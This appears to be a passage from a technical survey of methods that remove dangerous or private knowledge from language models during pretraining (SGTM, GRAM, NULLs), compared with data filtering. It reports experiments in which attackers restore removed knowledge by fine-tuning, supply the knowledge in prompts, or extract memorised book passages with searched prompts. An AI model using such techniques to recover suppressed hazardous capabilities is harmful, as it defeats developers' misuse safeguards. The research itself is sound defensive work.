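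Ward and colleagues found no such clear separation of gradients in exploratory tests of GRAFT. They distinguish two possible effects of the forget weights. The weights may make an unlabelled example easier to predict, which shrinks all its updates, as in the "oak" example. Or the weights may take a larger share of each update, which Ward and colleagues call absorption. The evidence for good performance with missing labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

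### Biology against weak and strict filtering

The second SGTM experiment used real labels, which contain natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and took each article's subject from Wikipedia's classifier. Biology, the forget data, made up 3.7% of the tokens. Weak filtering removed only the biology articles, while strict filtering also removed medicine, chemistry and environment. SGTM used 10% of the non-biology articles as retain data and left the rest unlabelled.

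The researchers converted losses into compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation. A high penalty is therefore good for biology but bad elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

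SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. An ordinary model would need about 1% of its full training to know as much biology as the SGTM model, and 5% to match the model trained with weak filtering. The increase in biology loss was spread over many tokens, so it is unlikely to have come from a few words given extremely low probabilities. An experiment that removed military knowledge gave similar results.

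Both filtered models improved on general knowledge because the same amount of computation went to fewer subjects. SGTM made general training less efficient, with a penalty the paper gives as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The harm to neighbouring subjects was much greater. Some of this harm is unavoidable, since medicine requires biology, but absorption may have added to it. Most medical articles were unlabelled, so the model could use the forget weights to learn from them, and deleting those weights would remove some medical knowledge.

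Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on other subjects. This conclusion comes from comparing SGTM with filtered models partway through training. A developer choosing between the finished models would have to decide whether removing the remaining biology knowledge justifies raising the penalty on medicine and related subjects from 7% to 38%.

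One SGTM run could in principle produce both a full model for vetted users and a reduced one for the public. But the standard version learned biology poorly even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. When the researchers also let biology texts train the embeddings and some output weights, and enlarged the forget part, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%. The penalty after deletion was 88%, lower than with either filter. GRAM, from Roland and colleagues, extends this approach to several switchable modules in one model. A variant of SGTM that masks only the first feed-forward matrix, similar to a method for isolating memorised passages, had a worse trade-off than either filter.

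### Relearning the deleted subject

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning all the weights on equal parts biology and other text. They counted the biology tokens each model needed to match an ordinary model's biology loss.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
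| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The standard in section 1 compares how fast a model relearns the removed knowledge with how fast a model that never saw the data learns it. By that standard, SGTM removed the knowledge, while RMU mostly suppressed it. The filtered models are imperfect baselines because they had learned some biology from articles on other subjects.

A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, whose general knowledge was no better than the SGTM model's. The SGTM model took about as long as the weakly filtered model to reach the target, but its loss on biology fell faster at first. The researchers infer that it had forgotten some of its biology only superficially.

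SGTM's resistance to relearning depends on applying it while the model first learns the subject. Jin and colleagues applied its masking rule to an already trained MoE. After they deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on hazardous biology, because the rule does not affect knowledge already stored in the original experts.

SGTM might still help later unlearning do less damage to other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the share of training steps that used SGTM, which produced models with different degrees of separation between biology and other knowledge. It reports that unlearning does more collateral damage when the two are more entangled.

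### The case for data filtering

Filtering is simpler than SGTM, works with any architecture and doesn't use computation to learn knowledge that the developer will delete. It also works on real hazards. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline while preserving the model's useful capabilities.

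The weakness of data filtering is inaccurate labelling. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025. When the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous material, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. If these rates held for tokens, a filter that removed 8% of a trillion-token corpus would discard about 45 billion harmless tokens and miss about 700 million hazardous ones. Adjusting the classifier's threshold to reduce one of these errors would increase the other.

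SGTM can leave doubtful texts unlabelled, and the model still learns from them. Tests on the bilingual stories varied both kinds of labelling error. When the classifier missed some of the Spanish, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did across most of the range tested. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering preserved English better in most cases.

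Filters may also improve. According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents gives a better trade-off. They also found that this works better in larger models and tolerates labelling errors if the model has enough pretraining computation. These findings weaken the argument that filtering must become less reliable as models grow. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole documents, so it is not yet known whether SGTM would keep its advantage over token-level filters.

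Neither approach solves the problem of entangled capabilities. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon. They hope gradient routing can remove a narrower set of capabilities than filtering would, but accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge.

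The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues used prediction loss as a proxy. A model that predicts biology articles badly might still answer some dangerous questions. Biology was also probably a larger share of their data than hazardous text would be in practice, and none of their models was an MoE. Even if SGTM removed the knowledge completely, a user could put the missing information in the prompt and ask the model to reason from it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM.

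## GRAM: dual-use knowledge in removable modules

Some knowledge is dual-use. A vaccine laboratory needs virology, but so does someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. A developer could serve both the laboratory and the public by filtering training data, but would need a separate training run for each combination of subjects. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that Anthropic and the software company AE Studio announced in July 2026, puts each sensitive subject in its own small module within a single model. The developer can then switch modules on or off for each group of users.

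Roland and colleagues, who developed GRAM, call the set of capabilities available in a deployment its capability profile. Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ profiles from one training run. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, had already recommended gradient routing for this kind of flexible access control. It also warned that if the removable part is too small to hold the dangerous knowledge, the model will store some of that knowledge elsewhere.

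### A core that always runs

GRAM starts from a dense transformer. In every layer it keeps a large feed-forward block, the core, which runs on every token, and adds a small group of neurons for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router. During training, the label of the text decides which modules run, and afterwards the developer decides. DEMix also used labels, but it had no such core.

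The table shows how training works in GRAM's main experiment. "Core" includes attention, the embeddings and everything else outside the modules.

| Text in the batch | Share of such batches | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | Core | Core |
| General | 20% | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Virology module |

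Two settings determine these percentages. One is $p_{\text{as}}$, the share of subject batches that update the core, which controls how strongly GRAM isolates a subject. At zero, virology papers never change the core, which is how SGTM treats labelled forget data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this strict version, but the main experiment used 0.5. A higher value lets the core learn about other subjects from virology papers, but it may also learn virology.

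The other setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is the share of general batches on which a random module also runs. A laboratory with access to the virology module will also ask ordinary questions, and the module's neurons add to the output on those too. If the module had never trained on general text, it could make those answers worse.

### Compute ratio

A small difference in loss can represent a large amount of training, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into compute ratios. They train an ordinary dense model on all the data, record its loss on each subject along the way, and fit a curve

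$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and the other symbols are fitted constants. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach any loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0.$$

The compute ratio of a model $M$ on that subject is then

$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}.$$

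Suppose $A$ is 8, $s_0$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the ordinary model ends with a loss of 2.972 after 20,000 steps. A second model has a loss of 3.185, which the ordinary model reached after about 10,000 steps, so the second model's compute ratio is 0.5. In this example, a loss only 7% higher halves the ratio. The compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used for SGTM is one minus the compute ratio.

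The ratio should be high on general text and on subjects the profile retains, and low on subjects it removes. Complete removal would give a ratio of 0, but even a filtered model, trained without virology papers, scores well above that because general text also helps it predict them. The realistic target is therefore the filtered model's score.

### Children's stories

The first test used the children's stories on which DEMix had failed, with four special topics and 44 general ones. The core had 1,856 neurons per layer and each module had 192, so the core and one module together were as wide as the ordinary model. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained on the general topics alone and the other four on the general topics plus one special topic each.

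The compute ratios for GRAM and filtering were, respectively, 0.95 and 0.96 on retained special topics, 0.94 and 0.96 on general stories, and 0.77 and 0.78 on removed topics. Turning a module off also changed the stories the model wrote. Given an opening in which a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home, the model introduced a small alien when the alien module was on and tiny robots when it was off.

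The averages hide large differences between topics. With all modules off, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on stories about bygone eras. The filtered model's ratios on these topics were 0.64 and 0.90, respectively. A model evidently learns most of what it needs for stories about bygone eras from the other topics, which no method of isolating the labelled stories can prevent.

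The researchers also tested the two settings on the stories. The table shows compute ratios for both extremes of $p_{\text{as}}$, with $p_{\text{cr}}$ fixed at 0.5.

| Subject batches that update the core | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Sharing improved the model's performance on every kind of story, including those it was supposed to forget. Strict isolation set the model back by about a tenth of its training on general stories and slightly more on the retained topics.

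Moderate values of $p_{\text{cr}}$ worked best. When modules never ran on general stories during training, the model scored 0.98 on those stories with all modules off, but only 0.87 with one on. When a random module always ran, the core came to depend on having one, and the model's score with all modules off fell to 0.79. At moderate values, the model scored about 0.93 either way.

GRAM can handle more than four topics. Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics to 20 while holding their combined share of training at 20%. The ratio on retained topics stayed at about 0.9, and the ratio on removed topics rose modestly, to at most about 0.74. NULLs, a method developed at the same time, is intended to support far more removable parts.

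### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general text included papers in the same format as those on the sensitive subjects, so that learning how papers are laid out would not count towards the modules' results.

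Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each of five profiles. The second was a model trained only on general text, then frozen and given a LoRA adapter for each subject. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget data. To test whether the removal would last, they fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. The table shows compute ratios averaged over the five profiles.

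| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appeared to remove the most knowledge, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it, so MaxEnt had mainly suppressed it. GRAM's removal was much more durable. The GRAM model still recovered somewhat more than the filtered models did (0.09 against 0.05), which suggests that its core had kept a little of the removed knowledge.

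The core kept surprisingly little of the sensitive knowledge. Half of the batches on sensitive subjects updated it, and the researchers used those texts three or four times as often as they would naturally occur. The core therefore updated on each virology text about 1.5 times on average, compared with once in the ordinary model. Blocking gradients therefore can't fully explain the isolation. Something like absorption may also contribute, although these texts were labelled.

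GRAM's lead over filtering on retained subjects is probably misleading. At this size, all the methods except the ordinary model were trained with a procedure that applied the same routing decision to all the text in a training step. In a check at 200 million parameters, this procedure lowered even an ordinary dense model's score on the special subjects from 1.00 to 0.76. Repeating the special texts made up for this loss in GRAM.

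The average for removed subjects includes Lisp, which makes removal of the hazardous subjects look more thorough than it was. With only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The model had lost nearly all its knowledge of Lisp, but it could still predict cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model three quarters of the way through training. Lisp has an unusual syntax, while much of the content of cybersecurity papers also appears in ordinary code and in papers on other subjects.

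### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, using more training data for larger models. They tested the profile that keeps virology and removes cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

| Parameters | General tokens | Removed, GRAM | Removed, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
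| 50M | 0.96B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100M | 2.1B | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 200M | 4.0B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 400M | 8.0B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 800M | 16.1B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2B | 40.3B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5B | 99.4B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the ratio on removed subjects fell for both as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more subject-specific material, which they can learn only from texts on that subject. Lisp alone does not account for the decline, because even if its ratio had fallen to zero in the largest model, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would have averaged 0.63, compared with 0.71 at 800 million parameters.

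These ratios compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The largest GRAM model, with a ratio of 0.42, predicts those subjects as well as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model trained on about 42 billion tokens. The smallest, with a ratio of 0.70, matches an ordinary 50-million-parameter model trained on about 0.7 billion tokens. Misuse depends on what a model can do, so a falling ratio does not mean larger models are safer.

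The improvement in resistance to fine-tuning is also partly a result of the test, which used the same half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was about 22% of what the smallest ordinary model had seen on each subject, but 0.2% of what the largest had. The researchers chose this budget to represent an attacker with limited resources. They expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

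The largest GRAM model also had a compute ratio of 1.51 on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, while all the smaller models scored between 0.94 and 1.02. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in training. For the largest model, they let a single step combine texts with different routing, but kept repeating the special texts even though this was no longer needed. In the check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged (0.70 and 0.69). The high virology ratio therefore probably does not affect the conclusion about removal, although the two largest sizes were each run only once.

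### GRAM and adapters

When labels were complete and only one subject was switched on at a time, adapters on a filtered model did about as well as GRAM, and removing them eliminated the sensitive knowledge slightly more thoroughly. Adapters are also easier to add to an existing training process, and they give a stronger guarantee because the base model never trains on the sensitive texts.

In an earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Roland and colleagues described GRAM as a gradient-routed mixture of experts, tested it on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and reported that it "preserves capabilities better than LoRA". The later paper reports roughly equal results for the two methods in its main test. This may be because its LoRA adapters used an optimised mix of general and specialised data.

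The form of the modules does not seem to matter. At 100 million parameters, GRAM performed about the same whether its modules were LoRA adapters or extra neurons, and fine-tuning a filtered model also gave similar results with either. Any difference between GRAM and adapters therefore comes from when and how the parts train. With both GRAM and adapters, a developer can also give partial access by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on the module's subject rises smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stays the same.

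GRAM did better than adapters when several modules were on at once, which neither method had trained for. Turning on all four modules instead of only the virology module lowered GRAM's score from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text. With adapters, both scores started at 0.95 and fell to 0.78 on virology and 0.76 on general text. Most of the 16 profiles turn on more than one module, so a developer could not rely on them if combining modules worked badly.

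Roland and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that all four adapters learned similar general corrections to the base model, since each trained on general text as well as its own subject. Turning them all on would then apply those corrections four times. GRAM's core, by contrast, trains throughout with modules switching on and off.

### When half the labels are missing

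GRAM's other advantage appeared when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. They tested this at 400 million parameters and switched off or deleted all modules afterwards. Filtering and adapters treat unlabelled text as general, while GRAM, like SGTM, runs and updates all its parts on that text.

| Method | General text | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
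| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning reduced GRAM's lead over filtering from 0.25 to 0.09, so much of the apparent removal was easy to reverse. The remaining lead is still useful, since GRAM was only 0.03 worse on general text. To achieve this, the researchers had to shrink each module from about 10% of the ordinary feed-forward layer's width to 1.25%. They also made the core slightly smaller.

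They also hid the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in the vocabulary of an ordinary chemistry paper. If none of the labelled examples resemble that text, the virology module may not specialise in it, and the core could learn it instead. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

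### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that entanglement limits GRAM, as it does SGTM. Roland and colleagues accept this and add that entanglement would make data filtering ineffective too. That is a fair defence of GRAM as a substitute for filtering, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to prevent misuse. The high ratio for cybersecurity shows how much can remain after removal, and filtering would not have removed much more.

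In the LessWrong comments on a post by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge. One reply was that removal would help even against users who put the knowledge in the prompt, because they would have to supply a large amount of virology text, and the developer of a closed model could monitor the prompt and intervene. Developers cannot rely on this monitoring when a model's weights are public, because users can run the model without it.

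Nobody has yet tested how GRAM interacts with post-training. Roland and colleagues say this stage could strengthen or weaken the separation. BAR's developers found that reinforcement learning on mathematics failed until they allowed the shared weights to change, so post-training a GRAM model would probably require changing its core too. If the training examples included virology questions, some of the answers could end up in the core. Leaving those questions out would avoid this, but the model might then be worse at using its virology module.

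As with SGTM, all the results are based on prediction loss. The researchers say that loss strongly predicts performance on other tests, but accept that it may miss something. In individual sentences, they also found that removing a module raised the loss mainly on technical terms, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about a herpes virus, and hardly at all on ordinary words. This makes it unlikely that the modules hold general language skills.

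### How developers restrict access today

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The company instead controls access to dual-use capabilities without changing the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models it released in November 2026 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two models.

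According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, the safeguards at that time had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer when a user asked Fable about certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the affected requests were harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

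These safeguards leave the knowledge in the model, so a user who gets past them can reach all of it. With a GRAM module switched off, that user could reach only what the core had learned. Access would also depend less on judging each request correctly. But a module can only be switched on, off or partly on for a whole subject. Switching off virology would make the model worse at answering both a student's question about how vaccines work and a request to make a virus more infectious, whereas a classifier can allow the first and block the second.

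GRAM would also let a developer delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, which is impossible when the only barrier is a classifier on the developer's servers. But a developer that serves vetted laboratories from the same model has to keep the modules on its servers, where a thief could copy them along with the core.

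## NULLs: millions of removable sources around a shared core

GRAM gives each sensitive subject its own module, which is practical for a handful of subjects. But a newspaper might want a single article removed, and nobody knows in advance which of millions of documents will have to go. FlexOlmo lets data owners withdraw, but it needs a whole expert for each owner. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposed NULLs, a design that learns from all documents together and can still switch off what it learned from only one of them.

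### A backbone and a pool of sinks

NULLs changes only the feed-forward layers. In the main experiment, each layer has 500 backbone neurons, which run on every document, and a pool of 8,000 other neurons called sinks. Each source, in this case a Wikipedia article, uses 100 of the sinks. A pseudo-random number generator picks them, with the article's identifier as its seed, so the same article always gets the same 100 and the developer needn't store a list. The output of the layer is

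$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{backbone}} a_i(x)\, v_i + \sum_{i \in \text{sinks}} m_i(s)\, a_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its output vector, and the mask $m_i(s)$ is 1 if source $s$ uses sink $i$ and 0 otherwise. A sink that the mask turns off has zero gradient, so an article trains only the backbone, its own 100 sinks and the rest of the transformer.

Two articles share $100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$ sinks per layer on average, and about 28% of pairs share none. With 6 million articles, each sink is active for about 75,000 of them, so only the combination of 100 sinks is specific to an article. There are about $10^{232}$ possible combinations, so the number of sources can grow without adding parameters for each one. The masks don't depend on content, so two articles on neighbouring villages overlap no more on average than an article on a village and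 one on a virus, whereas EMO encourages similar documents to share experts.

### Why facts from one source collect in its sinks

Nobody labels which facts are specific to an article. Ghosal and colleagues expect training to sort them, as follows:

1. The model reads an article with a fact found nowhere else, such as the year a village church burned down. The update stores part of the fact in the backbone and part in the article's sinks.
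2. The model reads other articles. All of them change the backbone and partly overwrite the fact there. Only 1.25% of them change any given sink, so the sinks keep more of it.
3. When the model reads the first article again, the sinks already supply much of the fact. The prediction error is smaller, and so is the gradient that reaches the backbone.
4. Eventually the sinks supply the whole fact. The backbone stops learning it, and other articles erase what remains there.

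A toy calculation shows why facts that many sources repeat stay in the backbone. Suppose that each document a neuron is trained on erases a millionth of what the neuron stores about an unrelated fact. Between two readings of the same article, the backbone is trained on 6 million documents and keeps $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of the fact. A sink is trained on 75,000 and keeps 93%. If 100 evenly spaced articles state the fact, the backbone is trained on one of them every 60,000 documents and keeps 94% in between.

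The idea comes from an earlier method for stopping models from reciting text they have read many times. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) first tried strict gradient masking, in which repeated stories updated only a set of memorisation neurons and all other stories updated only the general neurons. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the memorisation neurons did further harm, because the general neurons had come to depend on them during training. (SGTM and GRAM reduce this dependence by training the core on some text with the removable parts switched off.) With the sinks it used instead, every story updates the general neurons, and each sink is off most of the time.

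To test the explanation, the researchers showed a model the same story every 40 training steps. In ordinary training, the loss on that story fell each time the model saw it and rose again in between. With sinks, these swings were smaller late in training, which suggests that the sinks protect what they store.

The isolation in these early models was incomplete. An ordinary model that had read each of 100 stories 128 times had almost no loss on them. A model with sinks, tested with all of them switched off, had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories, so its general neurons had still memorised something. Each story used 30% of the sinks, and isolation broke down when each used 70%. NULLs uses 1.25%, which may be why it leaks less. NULLs also lets a developer switch off one source's sinks and keep the others in use.

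### Six million Wikipedia articles

For the main test of NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia for seven passes, or about 32 billion tokens in total. They then had GPT-5 turn factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored each fact by its truth ratio,

$$\text{TR} = \frac{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}},$$

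where $q$ is the question, $a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $W$ is the set of wrong answers, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$. The exponents make long and short answers comparable. If a correct answer of two tokens has a probability of 0.16, the numerator is 0.4, and if the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 4. The researchers count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

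The measure comes from *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning benchmark that put the wrong answers in the numerator, so a high ratio there means the model doesn't know the right answer. *TOFU* compares an altered model's ratios with those of a model retrained without the forget data. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result can depend heavily on whether the test uses the original answer or a paraphrase. Differences between models on the same questions are therefore more informative than any single ratio.

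Ghosal and colleagues also used a retrained model as their reference, and sorted the facts in the target articles into three kinds:

- Shared facts appear in several articles.
- Unique facts appear in one article, and the model retrained without it gets them wrong.
- Inferred facts also appear in one article, but the retrained model gets them right. It might work out which language the people of a French village speak, for example.

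To remove an article, they activated the most similar article's sinks instead of its own. The average truth ratio on unique facts then fell sharply, while the averages on inferred and shared facts held up, as they did in the retrained model. The inferred facts are an important check because, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position*, a retrained model may still answer some questions about the deleted data, so a lower score on those questions isn't always better. A model that refused them all would seem to have forgotten more, but it would behave less like a model that had never seen the article.

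The two gradient-based methods damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target article's own. These methods were gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target article, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a related method. Each ran for up to five passes over the article.

A NULLs model remembers more when each article has more sinks. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, going from 50 to 250 sinks per article, with the pool growing in proportion, raised the average truth ratio on single-article facts from about 1 to about 5.8, but had no consistent effect on what remained after removal. Shrinking the pool, so that articles shared more sinks, reduced what the model remembered and slightly increased leakage into the backbone.

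NULLs showed no clear loss of general ability. It averaged 56.0% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. But these tests could easily miss a small loss. The scores have standard deviations of about 1 to 1.5 points, and the ordinary model scored only 51% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. None of the four benchmarks requires a model to write its own answers, and EMO lost more on tests that do.

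### The Harry Potter books

The second test used a much larger source. Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, 3.8 billion tokens in all. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, then treated each cluster as one source and the books as another. They trained the reference model on the web text alone.

With the books' sinks off, the model matched the reference model in its loss on the books and on 200 questions about them. Given the opening sentence of the first book, it wrote about a city council, whereas with the sinks on it mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. The model was about as resistant as the reference model, measured by how long a passage a short prompt could extract.

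They then fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. NULLs relearned at about the same rate as the reference model, which meets section 1's standard for real removal. An ordinary model treated with NPO recovered within 10 steps.

In all these attacks, the books' sinks stayed switched off but remained in the model. Anyone with the weights and the books' identifier could regenerate the mask and turn the sinks back on. Switching off sinks therefore restricts access to the knowledge without deleting it, which may not satisfy a legal demand for deletion.

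Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete a source permanently by setting its sinks' weights to zero, but their experiments only switched sinks off. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one article would harm others, because each sink is shared by 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's sinks would remove an average of 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone ($0.9875^{55} \approx 0.50$), so a developer could honour a few deletion requests this way, but not thousands. GRAM's modules do not overlap, so deleting one leaves the others intact.

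A model may need extra storage if its developer wants to remove data without going back to the rest of the training set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal) proves that a model that can honour many such requests must hold more information about its training data than ordinary learning requires. The sinks hold this kind of extra information, and a developer who stores private text in them has to protect it.

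### Guessing the source

A user's question doesn't come with an article identifier. In the tests with sinks on, the researchers supplied the correct one. For real use, they propose storing an average embedding of each source's text, comparing the prompt with each embedding, and activating the sinks of the closest match. To remove a source, the developer takes it off the list of candidates.

If the guess is wrong, the model loses access to facts it has learned. Even a correct guess gives it only one source at a time. A user might ask which of two villages has the older church, when each church's date appears only in its own village's article. The model could use either article's sinks but not both. This is fragmentation, but it affects only rare facts because the backbone is always available. Ghosal and colleagues leave questions that draw on several sources to future work.

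### Removing a source and removing a subject

The Wikipedia test removed a source, while GRAM tries to remove a subject. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives these two goals different reference models. Removing a source means matching a model trained on the training data $D$ without $S$, the documents named in a request. Removing a subject means matching a model trained on $D$ without $S_{\text{full}}$, which contains every document on that subject, including those nobody has identified.

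Their example is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars, and a removal request that names two circles and a star. If the source is removed, the model still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the other ones, but it gets the star wrong. If the subject is removed, the model fails on all circles and stars.

The terminology is confusing because Triantafillou and colleagues call the first goal "untraining" and only the second "unlearning", while Yoon and colleagues use "machine unlearning" only for the first. Yoon and colleagues add that removing dangerous knowledge requires a policy decision about where the subject ends. For example, a rule against bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or also much of chemistry.

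NULLs suits private and copyrighted text, where removal requests usually concern particular documents and the model should keep the rest of its knowledge. It needs only a record of where each document came from, which is easier to obtain than a label for its subject. But the developer has to decide before training whether a source is a page, an author or a publisher, and Ghosal and colleagues have no method yet for requests that cut across those units.

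The backbone will also tend to retain text that many sources share. If 100 websites carry the same news article under different identifiers, the backbone trains on that article 100 times per pass. The 2025 experiments on memorisation sinks tested a similar problem by giving repeated stories inconsistent identifiers. The sinks still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but isolated the stories less well at 50%. A developer would therefore have to find copies and give them the same identifier.

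The tests of NULLs did not measure the skills a model learns from its sources. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. The model might no longer recite the solutions but still reason better because of them. In NULLs, such a general skill would probably be stored in the backbone, so switching off the sinks could not remove it. Leaving the skill in place would be acceptable only if a model trained without the solutions had it too.

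GRAM is a better choice than NULLs for hazardous knowledge. If each virology paper is a separate source and 100 papers describe the same technique, the backbone is likely to learn it, and switching off the sinks for all 100 papers would not remove it. Treating virology as a single source, like the Harry Potter books, should help with facts found only in virology papers, but those papers would still update the backbone whenever the model trained on them.

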